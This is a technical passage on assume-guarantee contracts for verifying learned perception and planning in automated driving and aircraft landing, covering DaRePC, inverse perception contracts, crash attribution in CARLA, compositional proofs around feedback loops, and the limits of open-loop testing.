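The contract's assumption A is that the state lies in R and the conditions lie in the stated range, and its guarantee G is that the estimate lies in M(x). If the system starts in R, conformance puts the estimate in M(x), and correctness then puts the next state back in R. Li and colleagues instead require conformance over a region that contains every state the real system can reach. They start from a region far larger than necessary, because relying on the exact reachable states could make the argument circular when the contract is supposed to help prove where the system goes.

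Enlarging M(x) makes the conformance condition easier to meet and the safety condition harder. When M(x) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but no useful system is safe. Shrinking M(x) to only the true value makes a system with a good controller safe, but no real network can conform.

To find a map between these extremes, Li and colleagues make M(x) a ball whose centre and radius depend on x. Their procedure, LearnContract, samples states and conditions, runs the actual perception code on them, and fits the centre by regression. It then fits the radius so that a chosen fraction of the samples falls inside. To show with confidence 1 − δ that true conformance is at most ε below the measured value, it uses

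n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. A margin of one percentage point at 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 34,500. Strictly, this formula applies to a contract fixed before the sampling, whereas LearnContract fits the ball to the same samples it counts. A fresh sample would remove the problem.

The refinement algorithm, DaRePC, searches for conditions in which such a contract is also correct. It starts with the full set of starting positions and conditions, learns a contract, and computes every state the aircraft could reach with any perception output the contract allows. If all these states lie in the safe region, the proof is complete. If at some moment they all lie outside it, DaRePC reports a counterexample. If only some lie outside, it splits the set of starting positions in two, removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and learns a new contract. It always keeps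 one nominal condition, in which the system is known to work.

### Landing an aircraft and flying a drone through gates

The landing system guides a simulated aircraft to a runway from 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angle. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a set of lighting conditions and a contract under which the aircraft stays in its approach corridor. The measured conformance to this contract was 92.4 per cent.

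The excluded conditions include ambient light close to normal, which is unsafe at some sun angles because glare hides the runway markings. Dimmer light is acceptable at the same angles because the sun compensates for it. An engineer who specified a minimum brightness by hand would probably have missed both.

All 30 randomly simulated landings within the approved conditions stayed in the corridor, but eight of the ten simulated outside those conditions did not. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 to 100–140 metres, along with the range of starting distances, DaRePC returned a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulations of that counterexample failed.

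The drone flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation of a laboratory, with varying fog and light. Its perception is less reliable, so Li and colleagues required only 70 per cent conformance. After 23 refinements, DaRePC accepted a small region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 simulations inside this region were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe.

The word "proved" overstates these results. The safety theorem requires every estimate to lie in M(x), but about 410 of the 30,000 estimates in the 30 safe landings fell outside it, roughly 14 per landing. The theorem therefore does not cover those flights, although the aircraft evidently tolerated the errors. The simulations are also few. A system that failed one landing in 20 would still pass 30 in a row about 21 per cent of the time.

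The conformance figure also depends on which states the testers sample. For the landing system, it was 92.4 per cent on the training samples and 98.6 per cent along the simulated approaches. For the drone, it was 72.4 and 93.6 per cent. The simulated flights happened to pass through states where perception worked better. With a different controller, the same network could encounter states where it works worse. Li and colleagues accept that their results hold only if the distribution of samples stays the same after deployment.

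### Using the contract to correct perception

During operation the true state is unknown, so a program cannot look up M(x). It can use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate y, the inverse contract returns every true state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small network to produce such a set for a real quadcopter that uses a camera to locate its landing pad. The training penalised sets that missed the true position or were too large. The quadcopter landed if the set fit within the landing tolerance, and otherwise moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while the same program without the learned sets succeeded in one.

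On test flights with about 300 measurements, the set missed the true position 0.19 per cent of the time, which can hardly be more than one miss. Sun and colleagues then raised the camera's buffer setting from 1 to 5, so that images arrived later. With the same camera and landing pad, this change alone raised the miss rate to 11.05 per cent and invalidated the contract.

Miao and colleagues use the inverse contract to override perception in a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. Their program picks the riskiest of the possible true states in R and passes it to the controller in place of the measurement. In dense fog, for example, the controller brakes for the shortest following distance consistent with the camera-based estimate. They tested 54 combinations of three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception,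 but 45 were unsafe with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and journeys in those 33 took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states that lay outside the learned sets, which contained 91.2 per cent of true states on test data. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe cases with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third, although the perception networks, roads and weather were the same. If their explanation is right, the violation rate of the perception contract depended on how the car was driven, so an engineer who measured conformance with one controller could not assume the same conformance with another.

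The method also requires states to be ranked by risk so that a command that is safe in one state is also safe in any less risky state. Following distance fits this, since braking that is enough for a gap of 15 metres is also enough for 25. Lane position fits only when the program can determine which side of the lane the car is on. Otherwise, the car might be near either edge, and steering away from one takes it towards the other.

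### Contracts for a learned planner

A perception network's output can be compared with the true state, but a planner has no single correct output, because two careful drivers may choose different speeds and paths in the same traffic. A planner's contract therefore has to define a range of acceptable outputs, and it can be attached in several places.

One option is a contract on the planned trajectory, the path and speeds the planner proposes for the next few seconds. It could require each plan to avoid every position other road users might occupy, and to end with the car stopped or with room to stop. Engineers can check this without knowing how the network works, and it covers steering as well as braking. The checker needs a prediction of what others will do, so the contract does not cover a pedestrian who moves faster than the prediction allows. The actuation component must also guarantee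 that the car follows the path closely. The car drives only a fraction of a second of each plan before a new one replaces it, but if the new plan fails the check, the car can follow the rest of the previous one. Without the stopping requirement, a three-second plan could satisfy the contract even if the car would hit a wall in the fourth second.

A condition linking inputs to outputs is simpler. M1, for example, requires the planner to request full braking when "safe" fails. Each step can be judged alone, without inspecting a plan. But someone has to write a condition for every hazard, and outside those conditions the planner may do anything. M1 does not restrict steering, so a planner could satisfy it and still drive into a parked lorry. It is also difficult to show that a large network always obeys the condition, and tests can find violations but cannot rule them out.

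A verified filter is a program that sits between the planner and the brakes and checks the condition. It passes on the planner's request while "safe" holds and replaces it with full braking when "safe" fails. The proof concerns this short, hand-written program, so the network needs no safety contract for that hazard. In the earlier example of a car at 70 km/h, the filter would take over whenever the estimated gap, less the sensing tolerance, fell below about 30 metres. A planner that often came closer would cause repeated hard braking, which annoys passengers and endangers the car behind. The filter also relies on the same perception as the planner, so it does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

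The filter is the best of these options for hazards that braking resolves, because it replaces a statistical claim about a network with a proof about a small program. Lane changes and junctions often have no single safe fallback command, so a trajectory contract suits them better. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that shielding, a form of filtering developed for reinforcement learning, checks the controller's actions, whereas a check on the perception network's outputs can catch an error earlier.

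### Finding the faulty component in CARLA

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, used contracts to trace crashes to components. They tested InterFuser, an existing AI driver, in the driving simulator CARLA. A model checker generated 144 traffic situations with two other cars on a three-lane highway, and they ran each in two kinds of weather. There were 62 crashes in the 288 runs.

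The top-level contract requires that the car not hit a vehicle in front. The perception contract limits the error in other cars' estimated positions to 2 metres along the road. The control contract requires braking when the estimated distance to the car ahead, minus those 2 metres, is at most the braking distance plus 1 metre. The braking distance at speed v is v²/(2 × 4.6), for a deceleration of 4.6 m/s². Goyal and colleagues proved that the component contracts, together with contracts for the surrounding traffic, imply the top-level contract.

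For the contracts, InterFuser's control is divided into a planner and a braking decision. The planner predicts ten waypoints and a collision-free distance. Its contract is an input-output condition: if the estimated positions indicate danger, the predicted distance must too. The decision component must then brake.

Because most violations did not end in a crash, the team also looked at the last unbroken period of danger before each one.

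| Contract | Runs with a violation (of 288) | Crashes with a violation in the final period (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole driver brakes in danger | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | 169 | 58 |
| Control | 127 | 52 |
| Planner, within control | 123 | 50 |
| Braking decision, within control | 105 | 45 |

The results show where InterFuser misbehaves, but they seldom single out one component. In 51 of the 57 crashes in which the driver failed to brake in danger, perception and control both broke their contracts. Perception alone did so in five and control alone in one. When control was divided into a planner and a decision component, both were at fault in 41 of 52 cases. The finer contracts still helped with debugging by revealing that the decision component sometimes did not brake even when the planner's distance showed danger, and that the planner made mistakes when another car was only partly in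 the lane.

When a crash follows a violation, obeying the contract might not have prevented the crash. In 61 of the 62 crashes, the car had too little room to stop throughout the final period, according to the study's braking formula. The formula treats the car ahead as stationary, so braking might still have helped in some of these crashes, but the study does not test this.

The traffic contracts raise a similar problem, because they had little chance to fail in the final periods. One applies only while the car is not in danger, so it could not fail in a period defined by danger. The others apply only while the car has room to stop, which was true in one of the 62 crashes. Over complete runs, the contract that applies outside danger failed in 146 of 288, mostly because other cars cut in. Goyal and colleagues conclude from the lack of failures in the final periods that the contracts' assumptions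 about other cars were correct, but some of the crashes may have begun with a broken assumption about traffic just before the period they examined.

### Contracts that are too strong or too weak

Goyal and colleagues revised their contracts repeatedly, using simulation to find contracts so strong that acceptable behaviour violated them, and a proof to find contracts too weak to imply the top-level requirement. When a component violated its contract but the car did not crash, they had to decide whether the component had a harmless fault, the contract was too strong, or a constant such as a safety margin was wrong. They could not decide this from the formula. For example, InterFuser violates their planner contract when it finds a clear path past a car that straddles two lanes. They argue that the driver should brake anyway, but another engineer could reasonably call the contract too strong.

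A contract can become too weak after it has been proved if a definition is changed for monitoring. InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres, so for monitoring the team counted a car as "ahead" only within that distance. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 4.6 m/s² needs 41 metres to stop. It could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead, but the monitor ignores that vehicle, so a planner that keeps accelerating towards it satisfies its contract. The proof does not reveal this problem because it used the original definition, without the 20-metre limit. Engineers need to repeat the proof with the exact formula they monitor.

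A contract that is too strong can still meet a low conformance target. Shrinking M(x) makes safety easier to prove, but more of the network's outputs then fall outside it. The drone's contract implies safety, but a 70 per cent target allows up to three in ten sampled estimates to violate it. Like M3 read frame by frame, this contract applies to each estimate separately, so engineers cannot compare the violation rate directly with a budget per encounter.

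For a given controller, the weakest assumption is the most relaxed contract engineers can give the network. If the network cannot meet even that, they have to change the system. They can retrain the network or add a sensor, or they can exclude the conditions in which it fails, as DaRePC does. Redesigning the controller may take less work. TaxiNet's contract is strictest near the edge of the taxiway, where only one command is safe, and a controller that reacted less sharply to a single estimate would take the aircraft there less often.

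## Proving that the contracts hold together around the loop

A perception contract usually assumes something about where the car is, and the planner's contract assumes something about what perception reports. Each component has to guarantee what the other assumes, so checking both contracts is not enough to prove that the car is safe.

Suppose component 1 guarantees that its output x is always at most 1, provided that y is always at most 1, and component 2 guarantees that y is always at most 1, provided that x is. Concluding from these two contracts alone that x and y are safe is circular, because each guarantee depends on the other. If x = y = 5, both assumptions are false, so both components satisfy their contracts vacuously, and the system is unsafe. This can happen if each component copies the other's current value without delay. Both contracts hold, and any shared value is consistent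 with the copying, including one that stays at 0 for an hour and then jumps to 5.

The composition formula in the 2007 report by Benveniste and colleagues is correct here but doesn't help. For this pair, it yields the assumption that at least one of x and y always stays at or below 1. That assumption would make the pair safe, but both signals are internal to the loop, so nothing outside the loop can guarantee it.

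### Guarantees that outlast their assumptions

The repair is to require each guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption has held, and to require a safe start. Component 1's contract becomes:

x(0) ≤ 1, and for every k, if y(0), …, y(k) ≤ 1, then x(k+1) ≤ 1.

Component 2 has the same contract with x and y exchanged. Induction shows that both bounds hold at every step. They hold at step 0. If they hold at every step up to k, then each component's assumption has held up to k, so x(k+1) ≤ 1 and y(k+1) ≤ 1. The copying components fail the new contract because x(k+1) equals y(k+1), and the assumption bounds y only up to step k.

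Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport built this one-step advantage into a composition theorem for concurrent programs in the 1990s. The argument rules out a first failure, so it works for assumptions that fail at some definite step, but not for assumptions that something will eventually happen. For example, suppose two cars at a junction each guarantee to go eventually, provided that the other eventually goes. Both can wait forever without breaking either contract.

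Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce the check on each component to two conditions on a single step. Let the component have state s, input i, next state u(s, i) and output v(s). The engineer chooses a set of safe states φ and checks, for an input assumption α and an output guarantee γ, that

- φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i));
- φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

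The output depends only on the current state, which earlier inputs have already determined, so the guarantee automatically holds for one step longer than the assumption. To connect several components, the engineer also checks that their guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply each component's assumption.

The hard part is choosing φ. "The car is within 0.8 metres of the lane centre" is a poor choice if the model includes the car's direction, because a car near the 0.8-metre limit and pointing outwards satisfies it now but not a moment later. φ must also limit the car's direction.

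For linear models, a computer can do much of this work. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) combines induction with linear programming to check contracts, and uses the method to prove a safety property for two automated vehicles. The paper restricts the starting states in the definition of a system, because a car that may start anywhere may start outside the safe region. It also requires that any input that has met the assumption so far can continue to meet it. Otherwise a step-by-step check could fail a component because of an input that no valid environment would produce. The composition rule covers components in a chain, not a loop. It lets the output at a given step depend on the input at that same step. This works in a chain, but it does not provide the extra step that a loop needs.

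### Weak and strong satisfaction

A moving car has no natural steps, so "one step longer" needs another definition. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give one for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. An automated car is such a system, because its position changes smoothly while its software switches commands at particular instants. They define two kinds of satisfaction:

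- **Weak:** if the input has met the assumption up to some time, the state and output have met the guarantee up to the same time.
- **Strong:** in addition, the output starts within the guarantee and stays there slightly longer than the assumption has held. "Slightly longer" means some further time δ > 0 or, if a jump comes next, until after that jump.

Weak satisfaction is enough for a chain in which the first component's guarantee implies the second's assumption. A counterexample in the paper shows that it is not enough for a loop. The state x starts at 0 and changes at a rate equal to the cube root of the input w, and the system may also jump to half the input. The contract says that if the input stays at 0, so does x. The system satisfies this weakly, since the cube root of 0 is 0 and so is half of 0. Now connect the output back to the input, so that w = x. Between jumps,

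dx/dt = ∛x, with x(0) = 0.

One solution is x = 0 forever. Another is x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2), which reaches 0.54 after one second although nothing has pushed the system away from 0. The input and output leave 0 together, so the guarantee never fails before the assumption does.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that strong satisfaction makes the loop safe if every output the guarantee allows also meets the assumption, and if the set of allowed outputs is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Suppose the output eventually leaves this set, and take the last moment up to which it has stayed inside. Because the set is closed, the output is still inside at that moment. The input equals the output, so the assumption has held too, and strong satisfaction keeps the output inside a little longer, which contradicts the choice of moment. With a guarantee such as "x < 1", x could rise to exactly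 1 and already be outside at that moment, so the proof could not use strong satisfaction to keep it inside longer.

Saoud, Antoine Girard and Laurent Fribourg had earlier developed contracts for purely continuous systems in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (2021). *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (Tan, Papachristodoulou and Dimarogonas, 2023) uses a continuous-time composition result for systems that are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state, a small change in the state alters the rate of motion at most in proportion. The cube root breaks this condition because it is infinitely steep at 0. Standard models of a car's motion meet it, but a neural network that switches from "steer left" to "go straight" after a tiny change in the image does not.

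Engineers can also turn weak satisfaction into strong satisfaction by leaving a margin. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud show that if a component weakly satisfies its contract and its output never jumps by more than β, it strongly satisfies the contract once the guarantee is widened by any amount greater than β. The loop is then safe if the wider guarantee still meets the next component's assumption. A car's position cannot jump, so β is 0 and a margin of a centimetre is enough. A lane detector's estimate may jump by a metre when the network misclassifies a line of tar as a lane marking, so its guarantee would have to be widened by more than a metre, which would make it useless.

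Only one component in the loop needs to satisfy its contract strongly. The paper proves that a strong and a weak component connected in series, in either order, satisfy their joint contract strongly. For a car, the delay between a steering command and the vehicle's sideways movement can provide the extra time. Perception can then have a weak contract that relates each estimate to the current position.

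### A lane-keeping example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let d(k) be the car's distance from the lane centre at step k, and e(k) the size of the error in perception's estimate of that distance, both in metres. The camera sees the lane markings less well as the car drifts, so perception guarantees

e(k) ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 × d(k).

The planner and the steering together guarantee

d(k+1) ≤ 0.2 + 1.2 × e(k).

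If the car starts within 0.8 metres of the centre, the error is at most 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 metres. The next deviation is then at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 metres, so by induction both bounds hold at every step. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side when centred, so it stays in its lane.

Combining the two guarantees gives d(k+1) ≤ 0.32 + 0.6 × d(k). The factor 0.6, the product of 0.5 and 1.2, determines whether deviations die out or build up. If the 0.5 in the perception contract becomes 0.9, the product is 1.08 and no finite bound follows. Even for a car that starts on the centre line, the permitted deviation grows to 0.32 metres after one step, 0.67 after two and 1.88 after five. The real car may still drive well, since both contracts describe worst cases that may never coincide, but the contracts no longer rule out the car leaving its lane.

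In general, if e(k) ≤ a + b × d(k) and d(k+1) ≤ c + g × e(k), with bg < 1, the deviation stays within

D = (c + ga) / (1 − bg),

provided that it starts there. The table shows how D depends on b when the other numbers stay the same.

| Perception error per metre of deviation (b) | Product bg | Bound on deviation (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 2.00 |
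| 0.8 | 0.96 | 8.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | none |

Control engineers call bg < 1 the small-gain condition. It means that one trip around the loop shrinks a disturbance, so the disturbance dies out. Kim, Arcak and Seshia connected this idea to contracts in *A small gain theorem for parametric assume-guarantee contracts* (2017). A parametric contract is a family of contracts indexed by a number. In the lane example, perception has one contract for each D, which guarantees an error of at most 0.1 + 0.5D if the deviation is at most D. The engineer looks for a value of D at which each component's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption.

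A product below 1 is necessary for this bound but not sufficient for safety. At b = 0.7, the bound is finite but allows the car to drift two metres, into the next lane. The bound keeps the car within its 0.85 metres only if b is at most about 0.52. The loop also magnifies constant errors. Adding 5 centimetres to a, the perception error at the lane centre, adds 15 centimetres to the bound when b is 0.5.

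Contracts written as a relation between deviation and error also cover recovery. Suppose one bad frame breaks the perception contract with an error of 1 metre, and the car drifts 1.4 metres from the centre. If both contracts still apply there, the bound on deviation falls to 1.16 metres at the next step, then to 1.02 and 0.93. Contracts that stated only the limits 0.8 and 0.5 would guarantee nothing after the bad frame, because both assumptions would have failed. Recovery still depends on perception meeting its contract at 1.4 metres, where it may detect the markings of the wrong lane.

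### A planner and a controller on different clocks

A car's planner may issue a new path several times a second while the steering controller acts almost continuously. Takayama, Iovine and colleagues prove contracts for this arrangement in *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026). The planner measures the state at regular intervals, computes a reference for the controller to follow, and holds that reference constant until the next measurement.

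The planner's contract assumes that the planner predicts the next measured state with an error of at most ε_E. It guarantees that successive references differ by no more than a set amount and, if the assumption holds, that the system approaches its goal. The controller's contract assumes that successive references stay within this limit and that disturbances are bounded. It guarantees that the system remains safe throughout the interval and is close to the reference by the end.

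Each reference depends only on the measurement at the start of its interval, so neither component needs the other's output from the same instant, and the proof can proceed one interval at a time. Good tracking in one interval keeps the prediction error within ε_E at the next measurement, which is what the planner assumes. The intervals must be long enough for the controller to settle, so a planner that updates too often can invalidate the proof.

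The controller keeps the system within its safe set whatever reference the planner sends, so safety does not depend on this exchange. Only progress towards the goal needs both contracts. If the planner finds no feasible plan, the old reference stays in force and the system remains safe, but it may stop making progress. Like a verified filter, this design keeps a learned planner out of the safety proof. However, finding a controller that can keep a car safe on its own is difficult. Takayama and colleagues demonstrate their controller in simulation on a battery and a supercapacitor, where fixed linear limits define the safe set. On a road, the safe set moves with the other vehicles, so the controller would depend on perception, as the filter does.

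### What design tools do with feedback

Tools that compose contracts automatically mostly avoid the circular case. In Pacti, by Incer and colleagues, a contract's assumption can refer only to the component's inputs. When one component supplies another, Pacti uses the supplier's guarantee to rewrite the receiver's assumption in terms of signals from outside the pair. When the signals run both ways, there may be no outside signal to use. The Pacti paper's text excludes loops in which both assumptions constrain the signals the components exchange, but its pseudocode is stricter and returns an error if even one does.

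*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* extends Pacti to a class of temporal formulas and also applies the stricter rule, which excludes some safe designs. If perception guaranteed an error of at most 0.5 metres in every situation, the planner could rely on that guarantee without circularity, but the algorithm would still reject the loop because the planner's assumption constrains the error.

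An engineer can get the lane-keeping loop accepted by moving the dependence out of the assumptions, so that perception assumes nothing and guarantees the relation e ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 × d. The engineer still has to prove the 0.8-metre bound separately. The GR(1) tool checks that a system always meets a limit by testing whether the system's rules over the next few steps directly imply that limit, but the 0.8-metre bound follows only from a safe start and an induction over all later steps.

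Another way to avoid a refusal is to cut the loop by treating one of its signals as an outside input. The GR(1) paper's emergency-braking example does this with the distance to an obstacle, although in a real car that distance depends on the car's earlier motion. A supervisor chooses a speed command from the distance, the vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 m/s, and a third component predicts the clearance one second ahead.

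The algorithm composes the three contracts and finds an assumption that none of them states: when no warning is active, the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away. This is useful to know, since the supervisor's commands may otherwise be too slow for the vehicle's contract. But warnings begin only at 15 metres, so the composed contract assumes that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away. A car approaching a parked lorry will break this assumption. Under the example's bounds, a car at distance d covers at most d/5 + 0.5 metres in a one-second step, so from 20 metres or more it can get no closer than 15.5 metres in one step. It therefore has to pass through the excluded range, and its contract then guarantees nothing as it nears the lorry. Most of the numbers in the example are illustrative, and an earlier warning would close the gap, but the algorithm cannot detect the problem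 because nothing in the model connects the car's speed to the next distance.

### Negotiating assumptions

When one component's guarantee does not satisfy another's assumption, the first has to guarantee more or the second has to assume less. Tan and colleagues automate this adjustment for systems of many interacting components, such as a line of vehicles or the heating of connected rooms. For each component, their method computes the widest range of inputs from its neighbours under which it stays safe. It can also compute the smallest region in which the component can guarantee to remain, given a range of inputs. Neighbours then adjust their contracts until every guarantee satisfies the assumptions that depend on it, without a central program solving for the whole system.

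The lane example shows how such a negotiation can fail. Suppose the carmaker wants a maximum deviation of 0.7 metres instead of 0.8. The planner then needs a perception error of at most 0.42 metres. Perception can guarantee this only within 0.63 metres of the centre, so the planner's limit tightens from 0.7 to 0.63 metres. Over the next three rounds the limit falls to 0.52, 0.34 and 0.03 metres, and then it becomes negative. No agreement is possible, because the constant errors alone produce a bound of 0.8 metres. With a target of 0.85 metres, the negotiation succeeds at once, because the planner needs an error of at most 0.54 metres and perception can guarantee that out to 0.88 metres.

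Tan and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, their method finishes and finds a solution whenever one exists, if the connections contain no loops or all the parts are alike. Vehicles in a line may meet these conditions. A perception network and a planner form a loop and are not alike, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### What the proof leaves open about a trained network

The induction proves that the whole system is safe if the components satisfy their contracts and the system starts safely. It cannot prove that a trained network satisfies its contract. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud explicitly leave methods for checking this outside their paper. Tan and colleagues compute their contracts, but they require polynomial formulas for the system's motion and its controller, which an image network does not provide. In the lane example, the proof represents the network only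 by the inequality e ≤ 0.1 + 0.5 × d, and both constants still have to be justified.

The inequality has to hold for every image the camera might produce at each deviation, in all the lighting and weather of the operational design domain. Local proofs like those of Păsăreanu et al. cover only small regions of that set, and tests cover only a sample. The planner's side has a similar gap because the factor 1.2 comes from a vehicle model, and worn tyres or a strong crosswind could make the real factor larger.

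Statistical evidence is hard to use in an induction, because every step relies on all the earlier ones. At ten steps per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. Let p be the largest probability, over all steps, that perception breaks its contract at that step after keeping it at every earlier one. The probability of at least one violation in the hour is then at most 36,000p. To keep this bound below 1 per cent, p must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. Showing that with 99.9 per cent confidence would take about 25 million independent test images with no violations, and consecutive frames from one drive are far from independent.

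The induction shows that the car stays within 0.8 metres of the centre while the contracts hold, so testers who want to rule out a first violation need to examine perception only in that range. They should measure how fast the worst error grows with deviation, because that rate determines whether there is any bound on the car's drift. The proof does not use the average error. Suppose a second network guarantees an error of at most 0.05 + 0.9 × d. Its guarantee is tighter than the first network's whenever the car is within 12.5 centimetres of the centre, so recordings of a careful driver could make it look like the better choice, but with this planner it gives no bound on how far the car may drift.

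## Deciding which assumptions recorded data can check

Testers can run every new version of a network on the same recordings, but the recordings contain only situations produced by another driver's actions. Krook and colleagues use four models and argue that testers can check the sensing model, M3, largely in open loop, provided that the recorded behaviour respects M2, the model of the surroundings. They argue that testers can also check much of the planner's model, M1, this way because it is a simple condition relating inputs to outputs, and that only the actuation model, M4, needs closed-loop testing. They offer no evidence for M2 itself.

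If this is right, a sensing team can record its data before the planner exists and keep using it after the planner changes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work similarly. It argues that a company can validate sensing offline on large labelled datasets, but not planning, because other drivers respond to the car and any change to the planning software therefore calls for new data on the same scale.

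### The claim, model by model

The claim about M1 mostly holds. M1 requires full braking whenever "safe" fails, so a tester can give the planner one set of inputs and check its request without moving a car. Recordings of careful drivers contain few moments when "safe" fails, but testers can generate the planner's inputs themselves because they are a short list of numbers. Gaps up to 100 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, combined with speeds up to 70 km/h in steps of 0.5 km/h, make about 140,000 cases. The exception is a planner whose request depends on its previous plan, because that plan is then part of the input and a log of another driver does not contain it.

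Checking M4 does need the loop, because no recording shows how the car would have slowed if the planner had requested something else. Krook and colleagues point out that the test can leave out the other components, so testers can send scripted brake requests to a car on a test track. The script should resemble the planner's real requests. A planner that brakes hard at every junction heats the brakes, and a test with cold brakes would then overstate how well the car slows.

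M2 limits the pedestrian's speed, but it also requires v ≥ 0, where v is the car's own speed. A log in which a human driver never rolled backwards is no evidence about whether an automated car will roll backwards when it releases its brakes on a hill. The requirement v ≥ 0 would fit better among the guarantees of the planner and the brakes.

The claim about M3 is the important one, and its proviso is too weak. Suppose the human drivers in the recordings slowed to 30 km/h before any pedestrian was within 25 metres. The braking rule derived earlier for M1 lets a car at 50 km/h keep its speed until the gap, less the sensing tolerance, is about 16 metres. With that planner in control, the camera will capture pedestrians at 16 to 25 metres from a car moving at 50 km/h, which the recordings never show. The car also covers those nine metres in 0.65 seconds instead of 1.1, so at ten frames per second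 the detector gets six frames instead of eleven. M2 holds both in the recordings and on the road because it places no conditions on the distances, speeds and viewpoints that differ between them.

### Perception as a passive observer

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, treat a perception system in an open-loop test as a passive observer. The scenario fixes every movement in advance, including the car's own, and the test measures only what the system detects. They leave out closed-loop tests because they want to compare several perception algorithms on the same raw sensor data. They know of no work on how perception in an open-loop test might influence the scenario, and they mention only that a car's active sensors could disturb the sensors of other automated cars.

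This describes the test correctly, but in service the detector's output affects when the car brakes, and therefore the distance and speed at which the camera takes its next image. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede in a footnote that the vehicle's actions might change how it views its surroundings, but say that data augmentation can get around this. Augmentation, which alters recorded images to imitate other conditions, can shift or rotate a picture slightly, but it cannot add a pedestrian who was hidden behind a parked van in the recording and would have been visible from a car one metre further left.

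Testers have a good practical reason to keep the planner out of perception tests. They could find out which perception errors are dangerous by injecting errors into a closed-loop simulation, but as Hoss and colleagues note, even a minor update to the planner would then force them to recompute the results. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, avoid this when determining which objects a detector has to find. They count an object as relevant if it could change the set of trajectories open to the car, given traffic rules, physical limits and the worst case for everything unknown. On a highway, the resulting list of relevant objects holds for any planner that meets those minimum requirements. Testers cannot learn from the list how often a particular planner will drive up to such an object at high speed.

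### Every input, or a rate

Who was driving matters for some contract claims but not for others. A claim about every input in a stated set, such as "the error is at most 0.5 metres whenever the car is within 0.8 metres of the lane centre", is true or false regardless of how often each input occurs. A single image from that set with a larger error refutes it, whoever was driving. A claim about a violation rate, such as "the detector breaks its contract in at most 0.6 per cent of encounters", depends on the mix of encounters, which depends partly on the driver.

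The lane-keeping example shows how recordings can mislead even when the claim concerns every input. Perception guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres plus half the car's deviation from the lane centre. If the recorded driver stayed within 0.1 metres of the centre, the recordings can show errors of up to 0.15 metres, and a tester might write that limit into the contract. But the planner and steering guarantee only that the next deviation is at most 0.2 metres plus 1.2 times the error. Even with perfect perception, they may take the car 0.2 metres from the centre, twice as far as the recorded driver went. With an error of 0.15 metres, the car may reach 0.38 metres, where the error may be 0.29, and one step later it may reach 0.55. The loop permits deviations up to 0.8 metres and errors up to 0.5.

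To fill the gap, a test driver can steer up to 0.8 metres to either side, in varied light and weather, while the camera records. If the error stays within its limit over that whole range, the induction shows that the car never leaves the range, so the recordings cover every deviation that the loop permits. A theorem in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) has the same structure. Under a robustness condition, it defines a region around the training data that the system never leaves and within which the perception error stays bounded. A controller can meet this condition only if the system responds weakly enough to perception errors and its planned path stays close enough to the data.

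To cover a set with a finite number of recordings, testers also need to know how much the error can change between recorded points. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) bounds the error at a new point by its distance from nearby training points plus a term for measurement noise, and extends this bound to all points with a stated probability. In the lane example, if the error changes by at most half a metre per metre of deviation and recordings are 10 centimetres apart, the error between them can exceed the error at the nearest recording by at most 2.5 centimetres. Deviation is a single number, but a camera image also depends on the sun, rain, road markings and traffic. Ten values for each of six conditions give a million combinations, and a network's output may jump between two nearly identical images. Complete coverage is therefore impractical for most image networks, and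 the contract has to state a rate.

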